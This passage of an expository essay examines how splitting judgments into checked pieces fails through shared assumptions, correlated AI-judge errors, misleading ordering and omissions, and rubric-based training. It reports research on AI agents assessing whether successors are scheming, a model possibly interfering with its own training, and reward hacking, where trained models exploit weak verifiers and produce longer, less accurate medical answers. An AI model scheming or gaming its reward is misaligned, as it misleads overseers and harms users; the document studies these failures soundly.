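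List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of at least two people who judge at least the propositions *P*, *Q*, "*P* and *Q*" and "not both *P* and *Q*". Each person's judgments are complete (they accept every proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No rule can always produce group judgments with these same properties and also meet the following conditions:

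- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The three judges illustrate why. Anonymity and systematicity together require the same verdict on any two propositions with the same number of supporters. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a valid contract and a breach" have two supporters each. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach, which implies the valid contract it has just rejected. The general proof also covers groups of other sizes, and Mongin (2018),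 in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the theorem as the first in a long list of similar results.

Groups get around the theorem by giving up one of its requirements. They can leave some questions undecided, or let one person settle conflicts. Discussion may also bring members' views close enough that the problem doesn't arise. For example, majority voting gives consistent verdicts for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all supporters are on one side and all opponents on the other. A group can also vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, which gives up systematicity.

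An organiser who splits a check among isolated people has in effect chosen a vote on the premises, because nobody has seen enough to vote on the conclusion. This can be a reasonable choice. Suppose three judges are each right about each of two premises 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the right result 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 70%. If one premise is false, voting on the premises wrongly finds the defendant liable 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. But isolating the people who check can hide a strong warning. If an organiser had asked each of the three employees about just one claim, all three might have approved, and the organiser would never have learned that they all opposed the plan.

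The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgments, and List and Pettit deliberately leave degrees of confidence aside. If the court counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0 and took averages, it would get 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for both. These figures are consistent, but the first two don't determine the third. If two claims are each 2/3 likely, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. Multiplying them gives 4/9, which is correct only if the claims are independent. For 20 claims that are each 95% likely, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 0 to 95%. So even perfectly accurate probabilities for the pieces don't determine the probability of the whole unless someone also judges how the pieces depend on one another.

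### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case where a mistake about dependence could be disastrous. They imagine a developer that uses AI agents to study whether the next generation of agents is safe. The results go into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

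One reason is that some pieces of a fuzzy task are themselves fuzzy. The assessment might require deciding how relevant an experiment on a specially built test model is to the new agent. A checker can confirm that the experiment's code runs and its figures are right, and still misjudge its relevance. That one misjudgment could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Debate and amplification depend on a single person being able to answer each of the smallest questions clearly and correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of them.

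The assessment can also fail even when every study is correct within its stated uncertainty. In debate, the pieces of an argument fit together by deduction, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing protocol that does this satisfactorily when the uncertainties are related. They expect such relations to be common, since copies of an agent share training, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions.

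Some of these connections are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique, but someone who compares the papers two at a time can miss others. Suppose three studies are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong studies is always one or three, with all four possible patterns equally likely. Knowing that one study is wrong doesn't change the chance that any particular one of the others is wrong. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every study based on the assumption that it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

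Bowkis and colleagues think these problems will be worse for AI research than for human research, because agents resemble one another more than people do and can produce far more studies to combine. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" and so reveal its purpose to the model under test. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, and a funder who wrongly chooses A would usually lose only money and time. But a developer that wrongly deploys a scheming system may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

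Hypothetical numbers, which Bowkis and colleagues do not give, can illustrate their example of ten papers that share an assumption. Suppose a safe system passes each of ten studies with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, so a pass is three times as likely if the system is safe. Someone who starts with even odds, sees ten passes and treats them as independent will conclude that the odds of safety are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1.

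Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that an unsafe system would then also pass each study with probability 0.9. The odds become

0.9^10 / (0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10) ≈ 10

The chance that the system is unsafe is therefore about 1 in 11, instead of 1 in 59,050. The table gives the odds after different numbers of passes.

| Studies passed | Odds of safety if independent | Odds with the shared assumption |
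|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

More studies of this type can never raise the odds above 10 to 1, because there is a 10% chance that all of them are worthless as tests. The first three studies provide most of the evidence, and the last five add almost nothing.

A single argument has the same kind of ceiling. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

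P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, its overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be even higher. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. The correction matters mainly for extreme figures. It would hardly change a forecast that A has a 40% chance of success, but it is a good reason to distrust odds of 59,049 to 1.

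More agreement can even reduce confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. On these figures, if guilt and innocence start out equally likely, guilt is about 94% likely after three unanimous witnesses but only 59% likely after ten. Witnesses at an unbiased line-up disagree so often that ten identical answers probably mean the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues see a similar idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had voted to condemn. By contrast, further passes in the ten safety studies never lower the odds that a system is safe, because a failed assumption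 lets an unsafe system pass only as often as a safe one.

People would not necessarily be overconfident about a large body of AI research. They might know that it contains hidden flaws and give it little weight. The developer would then avoid a false sense of security, but a thousand new studies might persuade nobody, even of conclusions that are true.

### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

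The remedy of having five checkers vote on every step depends on their making different mistakes. Recent tests of AI models as judges suggest that they often don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges who would supply about as much information is

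*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the main set of questions, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% under independence. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the annotators had disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable minority readings. But the judges were also equivalent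 to only about two independent judges when choosing the better of two AI responses.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

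Hossain and colleagues got more independence by adding five small, weaker open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three strongest models alone achieved 93.3%. Choosing checkers purely for their independence could therefore lead to worse verdicts.

### Long lists of conditions that make things look too unlikely

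Ignoring dependence made the ten safety studies look too convincing, but it can also make a plan look hopeless. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% for all six. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's later admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

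Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, used the forecast in 2016 as an example of what he named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a very small number. He argued that people who do this often fail to update each stage's probability on the success of the earlier ones, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

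Failing to update can have a large effect even when every figure looks reasonable. Suppose A must reach six milestones. There is a 20% chance that its team is excellent and will reach each one with probability 0.95, and an 80% chance that it is mediocre and will reach each with probability 0.4. The chance of reaching any particular milestone is then 51%, and 0.51^6 is 1.8%. But the true chance of reaching all six is

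0.2 × 0.95^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6 ≈ 15%

A team that has reached four milestones is probably excellent, so its chance of reaching the fifth is 89%. If six isolated checkers each accurately estimated the chance of reaching one milestone, and an organiser multiplied their estimates, the result would be about an eighth of the true chance of reaching all six.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities has a similar effect. The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* describes a claim that is really 90% likely, which someone splits into 24 conditions. If people give each condition a probability of 95%, the product is only 29%. To get 90%, they would have to give each condition about 99.6%, and few people would be comfortable with a figure that high. Anyone who wants to make the claim look unlikely can add more conditions.

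Several people objected to calling this a fallacy. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), replied that each of his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account, and that he had looked for alternative routes and found them much less likely. He conceded that it is hard to imagine properly how surprising success at the earlier stages would be. But he thought the method was good in general, and pointed out that businesses use it with fair success to estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase. He thought two examples were too few to show that it usually fails. In the comments on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament,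 recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

Kaufman seems right about the method, since multiplying correctly conditioned probabilities is a rule of probability. A single surprising nomination also can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong. But the method may be biased in practice, and *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues, with a stated confidence of 75%, that it gives systematically low answers. This matters for splitting because isolated checkers are especially likely to give unconditioned probabilities, since they don't know what the earlier stages were or what success at those stages would reveal.

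Listing alternative routes to an outcome, instead of the stages it requires, can make the probability estimate too high, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of leading to the outcome, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If people give each route 10% because they are reluctant to go lower, their estimate becomes 65%.

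### Taking dependence into account

The most direct remedy is to model the dependence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it affects and a table of probabilities for each. For the ten safety studies, it would have one point for whether the system is safe, another for whether the shared assumption holds, and arrows from both to every study. The network needs only 42 probabilities, whereas a complete description of these 12 yes-or-no quantities without such a structure would need 4,095. It would correctly give odds of 10 to 1. If nobody thought to include the shared assumption, the network would instead give 59,049 to 1, and the diagram could make that figure look credible. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers have proposed such networks for safety cases, but warn that some connections will be unknown.

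Using fewer pieces leaves fewer verdicts to combine. If an organiser merges the 20 steps into five pieces of four steps each, a sound argument is more likely to pass as long as checkers approve each sound piece more than 81% of the time, since 0.95^4 is about 0.81. Whether they can depends on how much harder the larger pieces are to judge. With a large body of research, someone also has to choose which few studies to rely on. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI agent makes that choice, the funder avoids having to combine the evidence but has to trust the agent.

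They suggest one way to test such an agent. The agent would write a few new studies to capture the findings of a large body of research, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. Good predictions would show that little had been lost, and people could check the smaller set more thoroughly. But if the original studies all relied on a false assumption, new studies that captured them faithfully would probably rely on it too.

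The organiser can also look for evidence that fails for different reasons. After ten passes, an eleventh from a study with the same assumption leaves the odds of safety at 10 to 1. A pass from an equally informative study that doesn't need the assumption raises them to 30 to 1. A favourable result from a direct test of the assumption raises them to about 82 to 1, if the test gives that result 90% of the time when the assumption is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend a second, independent argument, because two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either one is. Barrett and colleagues hope that several diverse arguments for the same claim might make high confidence in a safety case easier to reach. They also propose replacing a panel of human experts with AI models to make estimates reproducible, but any errors the models share would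 be reproduced too.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI checkers on a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure which ones err together, then choosing the voting rule accordingly. When they tried an automatic method for choosing the rule on eight new sets of factual claims, it chose ordinary majority voting every time. The measurement may therefore be more useful for deciding how far to trust a vote than for finding a better way to count it. A funder comparing A and B has no trusted answers for the fuzzy pieces, and testing the checkers on easier questions might not reveal the same shared mistakes.

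The remaining option is to judge separately how the verdicts depend on each other. Each checker could list the data, methods and assumptions behind their verdict, and one person could then use the lists to work out which verdicts would be undermined if a given assumption were false. Some of this is straightforward, such as noticing that three studies used the same dataset. The rest is a holistic judgment, and the person making it has to see all the pieces, so the checking is no longer fully independent. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well AI agents combine related forecasts of events whose outcomes are known, which would at least measure the skill this person needs. However, checkers can list only the assumptions they know they are making, so a false assumption that everyone takes for granted may not appear on any list.

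## When every piece passes and the whole is still wrong

The recommendation to fund A can be wrong even if the people who check it make no mistakes. Suppose the quoted figures match their sources, the forecasts are as good as anyone could make them, and every assumption on the checkers' lists is true. The recommendation may still connect its true statements in a way that gives a false impression, or the fact that should have decided the matter may not appear in any piece.

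### True statements in a misleading order

Suppose a team had a target of 60% accuracy for its pilot study, and the pilot reached 62%. One checker confirms the target and another confirms the result. If the team chose the target after seeing the result, both checkers are right, but meeting the target means very little.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a collection of more than 5,000 texts with this kind of flaw. It is named after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to give them a new meaning. They started with 1,303 television transcripts and works of literature, and a correct summary of each. GPT-4o mini broke each summary into a list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new story as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. In one illustration, Amy leaves Mike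 after he has been violent, and later goes out with John. The false version includes only events that really happened, but it puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

Each summary had four false versions. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15% were. Evaluators scored correct and false summaries against the source. The table gives the AUC, which is roughly the chance that a correct summary gets a higher score than a false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

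| Evaluator | All versions | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, fact by fact | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| Best sentence-by-sentence evaluator | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole summary | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, facts and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

The fact-by-fact evaluator gave high scores to both correct and false summaries. Those scores were reasonable for the individual facts, but they made the evaluator useless for telling the summaries apart. The same model did better when it evaluated the whole summary, though 64% is still poor.

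The last row is a repair that Zheng and colleagues proposed. It separates events from descriptions that hold at any time, such as how many hearts an octopus has, and checks each one as before. A model then sorts the confirmed events into their order in the source and their order in the summary. If *α* is the share of facts that are events, the score is

*α* × (share of events confirmed) × (share of event pairs in the right order) + (1 − *α*) × (share of descriptions confirmed)

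A summary might contain eight events and two descriptions, all true, but put 40% of its event pairs in the wrong order. If the accuracy of the events is multiplied by the share of pairs in the right order, the summary scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. Checking only the facts would give it a perfect 1.

Adding a check on the order of events is a large improvement over checking facts alone, but it only makes the split method perform as well as the same model reading the whole summary. The researchers knew to add this check because they had made the stories false by changing the order. It would miss a summary that kept the right order but gave the wrong event as the cause of what followed. The model that sorts the events also has to see all of them, which isolated checkers cannot do.

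The models in this comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better with whole summaries. But a stronger model would not make fact-by-fact checking work, because even a perfect checker of single facts would approve every fact in both versions and have an AUC of exactly 50%.

An organiser who thinks of a relation between two pieces can make it a separate piece to check. For example, "Did the team set the target before it saw the result?" is about as easy to check as the target itself. But any two pieces can be related by order, cause, shared data and much else, and nobody would write out a question for every relation. Someone has to sense which relations matter, and this is easier for a person who has read the whole story.

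### Branches missing from the tree

Even someone who looks at the whole list of pieces may not notice what is missing from it. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

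People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system or vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only about 14%. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. In a related test, people thought a branch was more important when it was shown as two branches, so a list's layout can change the weights people assign as well as hide what is missing.

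The psychologists Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested in 1988 that people may have moved some of the missing causes to the remaining branches, for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. If so, people overlooked less than the figures indicate. This offers little reassurance when the missing cause doesn't fit any remaining branch, as with vandalism.

So adding an "anything else" row to the funder's five pieces would probably not be enough. Ought's judges had a similar weakness, since most of the false claims they accepted lacked a key piece of evidence and nobody noticed it was missing.

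### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether AI judges notice omissions. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that was correct but left something out counted as partly supported. The judges worked in four ways:

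- They judged the candidate whole, using a short list of qualities that included completeness.
- They split the candidate into claims and looked for each one in the reference.
- They split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the candidate.
- They split both.

One of the three datasets, ASQA, consists of ambiguous questions with several right answers. Half of the candidates copied the reference exactly, and the rest gave only the first half of the right answers. The table shows how often the judges chose the intended label.

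| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judge whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

When GPT-4.1 split the candidate answer, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers, because it could confirm every claim they made. When it split the reference answer, it recognised 87%. Asking for completeness did not solve the problem. In a smaller test of 50 answers, Opus split the candidate answer with an instruction to assess "factual accuracy and completeness" and was right only 78% of the time, compared with 88% to 94% for judging answers whole.

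The other two datasets fit the same explanation. In one, the answers are long lists, and splitting the candidate again did worst, although judging it whole was right more than 99% of the time, which left little room for improvement. In the other, the wrong answers are common misconceptions, so a judge can find the false claim in the candidate itself. On that dataset, splitting the candidate did at least as well as judging it whole with every model.

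Splitting the reference works because the reference lists what the answer ought to contain. It also suits Zhang's original labels, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the reference's answers in half. Zhang also personally labeled 60 examples, and accepted nine of the incomplete ASQA answers as good enough. By those labels, splitting the candidate got one or two more examples right than judging the answer whole, and splitting the reference did worst. In another test, models wrote their own full answers to ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of these, though some may have been incomplete.

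A judge with a list of everything that could be mentioned can therefore be too strict, but without any list the judge may miss a decisive gap. The funder has no reference answer for A and B, so someone would first have to write down what a good recommendation must cover, and the check would be only as complete as that list.

### The case for grading by criterion

Developers already write such lists, called rubrics, for tasks that have no single right answer. Each rubric contains weighted criteria that are scored separately, and many training methods use a different rubric for every question. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the main arguments for rubrics. An overall score compresses many qualities into one number, whereas separate criteria show which part of an answer failed and let another grader repeat the check.

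Grading criteria separately may also keep the judge from having to divide its attention among them. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had two AI models grade student essays that people had also graded. On one set of argumentative essays, they compared grading all the criteria in one request with grading each in a separate request. They measured agreement with the human graders by Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two graders rank essays in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

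Separate requests improved agreement in eight of ten comparisons, though the gains were small. GPT-4o's agreement on the essays' organisation rose from 0.448 to 0.497. Making the criteria more detailed, by adding sample essays and more context to the separate requests, raised it further to 0.544 but lowered the other model's agreement from 0.547 to 0.529.

Huynh and colleagues also found that agreement tended to fall when they combined the scores cautiously, counting one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This fits much older evidence that human judges often scored the parts of a case well but lost information when they combined them. The finding supports grading by criterion as a way to gather information. Training a model on the total score is a more demanding use, because it can reward the model for exploiting whatever the criteria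 overlook.

### What happens when a model trains on a rubric

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not met, and training changes the other model to earn a higher total. If *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 when the verifier finds that it holds and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

*R* = (Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)) / Σ |*w*ₖ|

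The plus sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights, and the minus sum covers faults, which have negative weights. Suppose a rubric has 10 points for desirable features and one fault worth −2. An answer that earns 7 of the 10 points and avoids the fault gets a score of (7 + 2)/12, or 0.75.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train a small language model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same criteria but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier's marks matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier's matched on 92% of each.

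Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the verifier's newly given credit was rejected by all three panel members. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and the reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models trained with the weak verifier learned to exploit it in the same way.

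The difference between the verifiers also mattered on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 steps, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, and accepted claims that the answer only implied or material that was only on the same topic. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort more than 53,000 of these errors because every criterion had its own verdict. With only an overall score, they would have had far less to examine. This is good evidence that rubrics make diagnosis easier.

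They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. At intervals during training, they had the model write an answer with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write that answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as training succeeds. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. This could tell a developer when to stop training, but the measure defines a good answer by the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric was incomplete.

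### Better scores and worse answers

A better verifier mostly prevents wrong verdicts on the pieces. But in the medical run with the strong verifier, the trained model's answers still seemed to get worse. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

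| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% for being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is fairly easy, but nobody can list all the ways an answer could mislead or bury its main point. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

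The reversal may be smaller than it looks. The judges without the rubric still had a list of five qualities to rate, and their instructions favoured short, accurate answers over long ones with several errors. The scale for correctness depended on the number of errors, so a long answer could get a lower rating than a short one even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. No doctors compared the answers as wholes, either. Still, a patient who reads twice as many false claims is probably worse off, whatever the proportion, and the rubric gave almost no weight to that harm.

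*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in other models and attributes it more to the reward formula, which adds up points, than to gaps in the rubric. It argues that easy criteria can make up for a failed essential one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to go to hospital and 2 points for each of five easier items, such as advice to drink water. An answer that recommends hospital and includes one easier item scores 7 out of 15, while one that omits hospital but includes all five easier items scores 10. The more dangerous answer gets the higher reward even if the verifier judges every criterion correctly.

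Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending a risky test that the patient did not need changed it by 0.3. A model trained on this reward answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The answer failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text.

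### Making the essential criteria count

A natural repair is to group related criteria and give credit only if every criterion in the group holds. This changes which improvements raise the score most. Suppose a group contains one hard criterion, which the model meets 20% of the time, and two easy ones, which it meets 90% of the time each, all independently. Raising one easy criterion to 100% increases the chance of earning the group's points by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.8 percentage points. Raising the hard criterion to 30% increases it by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 percentage points. If the criteria were equally weighted and added up instead, both improvements would raise the expected score by the same amount.

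*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared several rewards for medical questions, using two measures. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. An AI judge scored both.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
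|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none, so length alone does not explain the fall. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which also gives each group a failure clause. A fault named in that clause, such as delaying urgent care, cancels all of the group's credit. A model trained to imitate sample answers from the same collection scored 66.3 on appropriateness, so the training material did not cause the fall.

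The fifth row matters most for splitting. A judge who read the whole checklist and gave one score, without any tally of the items, produced results as good as the most elaborate grouping. Similarly, Kahneman's army interviewers formed useful overall impressions once they had scored the separate traits.

None of these repairs restored appropriateness to its original level, and even with the best method, the model's answers were about three times as long as before training. Credit still adds up across groups, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing another. Putting every criterion into a single group would prevent this, but such a strict rule makes learning harder. Training compares several answers to the same question, and with a single group, about two-thirds of these sets received identical rewards, which gave the model nothing to learn from.

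The results also depend on the subject. Adding up criteria lowered appropriateness by about 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, and the rewritten groups 7.5, so grouping does not fix every bad rubric.

Another repair is to make the reward depend on meeting essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels every criterion as essential or additional. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise it gets the usual weighted sum. Under this rule, the answer that left out the hospital would score 0 instead of 10 out of 15.

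Models trained with their method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 tests of questions about images than models rewarded only for correct final answers. The method included several other changes, such as using programs to check parts of an answer wherever possible, so the gains do not show how much the gate contributed. Most of the tests also had known correct answers, which makes it easier to decide what is essential. For A, a physicist might find it obvious that the existence of a working instrument should be a gate, while a less informed organiser might list it as one advantage among many or leave it out.

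In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a model to write fiction. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories were not consistently better than the original model's. To keep the model from settling into ways of exploiting a fixed list, they also tried starting with one criterion and adding another every 100 steps, with the newest getting half of the total weight. In this version, the judge compares pairs of stories on each criterion, which makes it harder for every story to reach the maximum.

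Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also improved results on HealthBench, including a 25.4% gain on the criteria that doctors had agreed on, the kind on which the model trained on added-up criteria did badly. This is encouraging evidence that training on criteria need not make answers worse. Introducing the criteria gradually gives the model less time to exploit each one, but it doesn't account for considerations that nobody thought to list.

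### Checking that nothing is missing

Some splits are logically complete. Every number in a range lies in one half or the other, so the debaters who counted primes could not leave any out. Ending a list of causes with "all other problems" also makes it complete, but then someone has to judge how much that last item contains, and people did this badly with the fault trees.

Past results can sometimes replace that judgment. Suppose 12 of a funder's earlier projects failed, 4 of them for reasons that were not on any reviewer's list. The funder could then expect roughly a third of future failures to have unlisted causes, though 12 cases give only a rough estimate. Different people can investigate the 12 failures separately, without weighing A against B. The funder would learn how far to trust the list, but not what is missing from it or whether A or B is more at risk. For a new kind of research,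 the funder may have no comparable projects to count.

Several people can search for omissions independently, then compare their lists to estimate how many they all missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer lists 12 considerations, another lists 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8, or 15. Together the reviewers have found 14, so about one is missing.

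The estimate assumes that reviewers find considerations independently and that all considerations are equally easy to find. But two physicists will both think of the obvious points and may both overlook the same legal problem. Their lists will overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low. This is a particular concern with AI reviewers, because AI judges so often make the same errors. The method also counts a trivial consideration and a decisive one equally.

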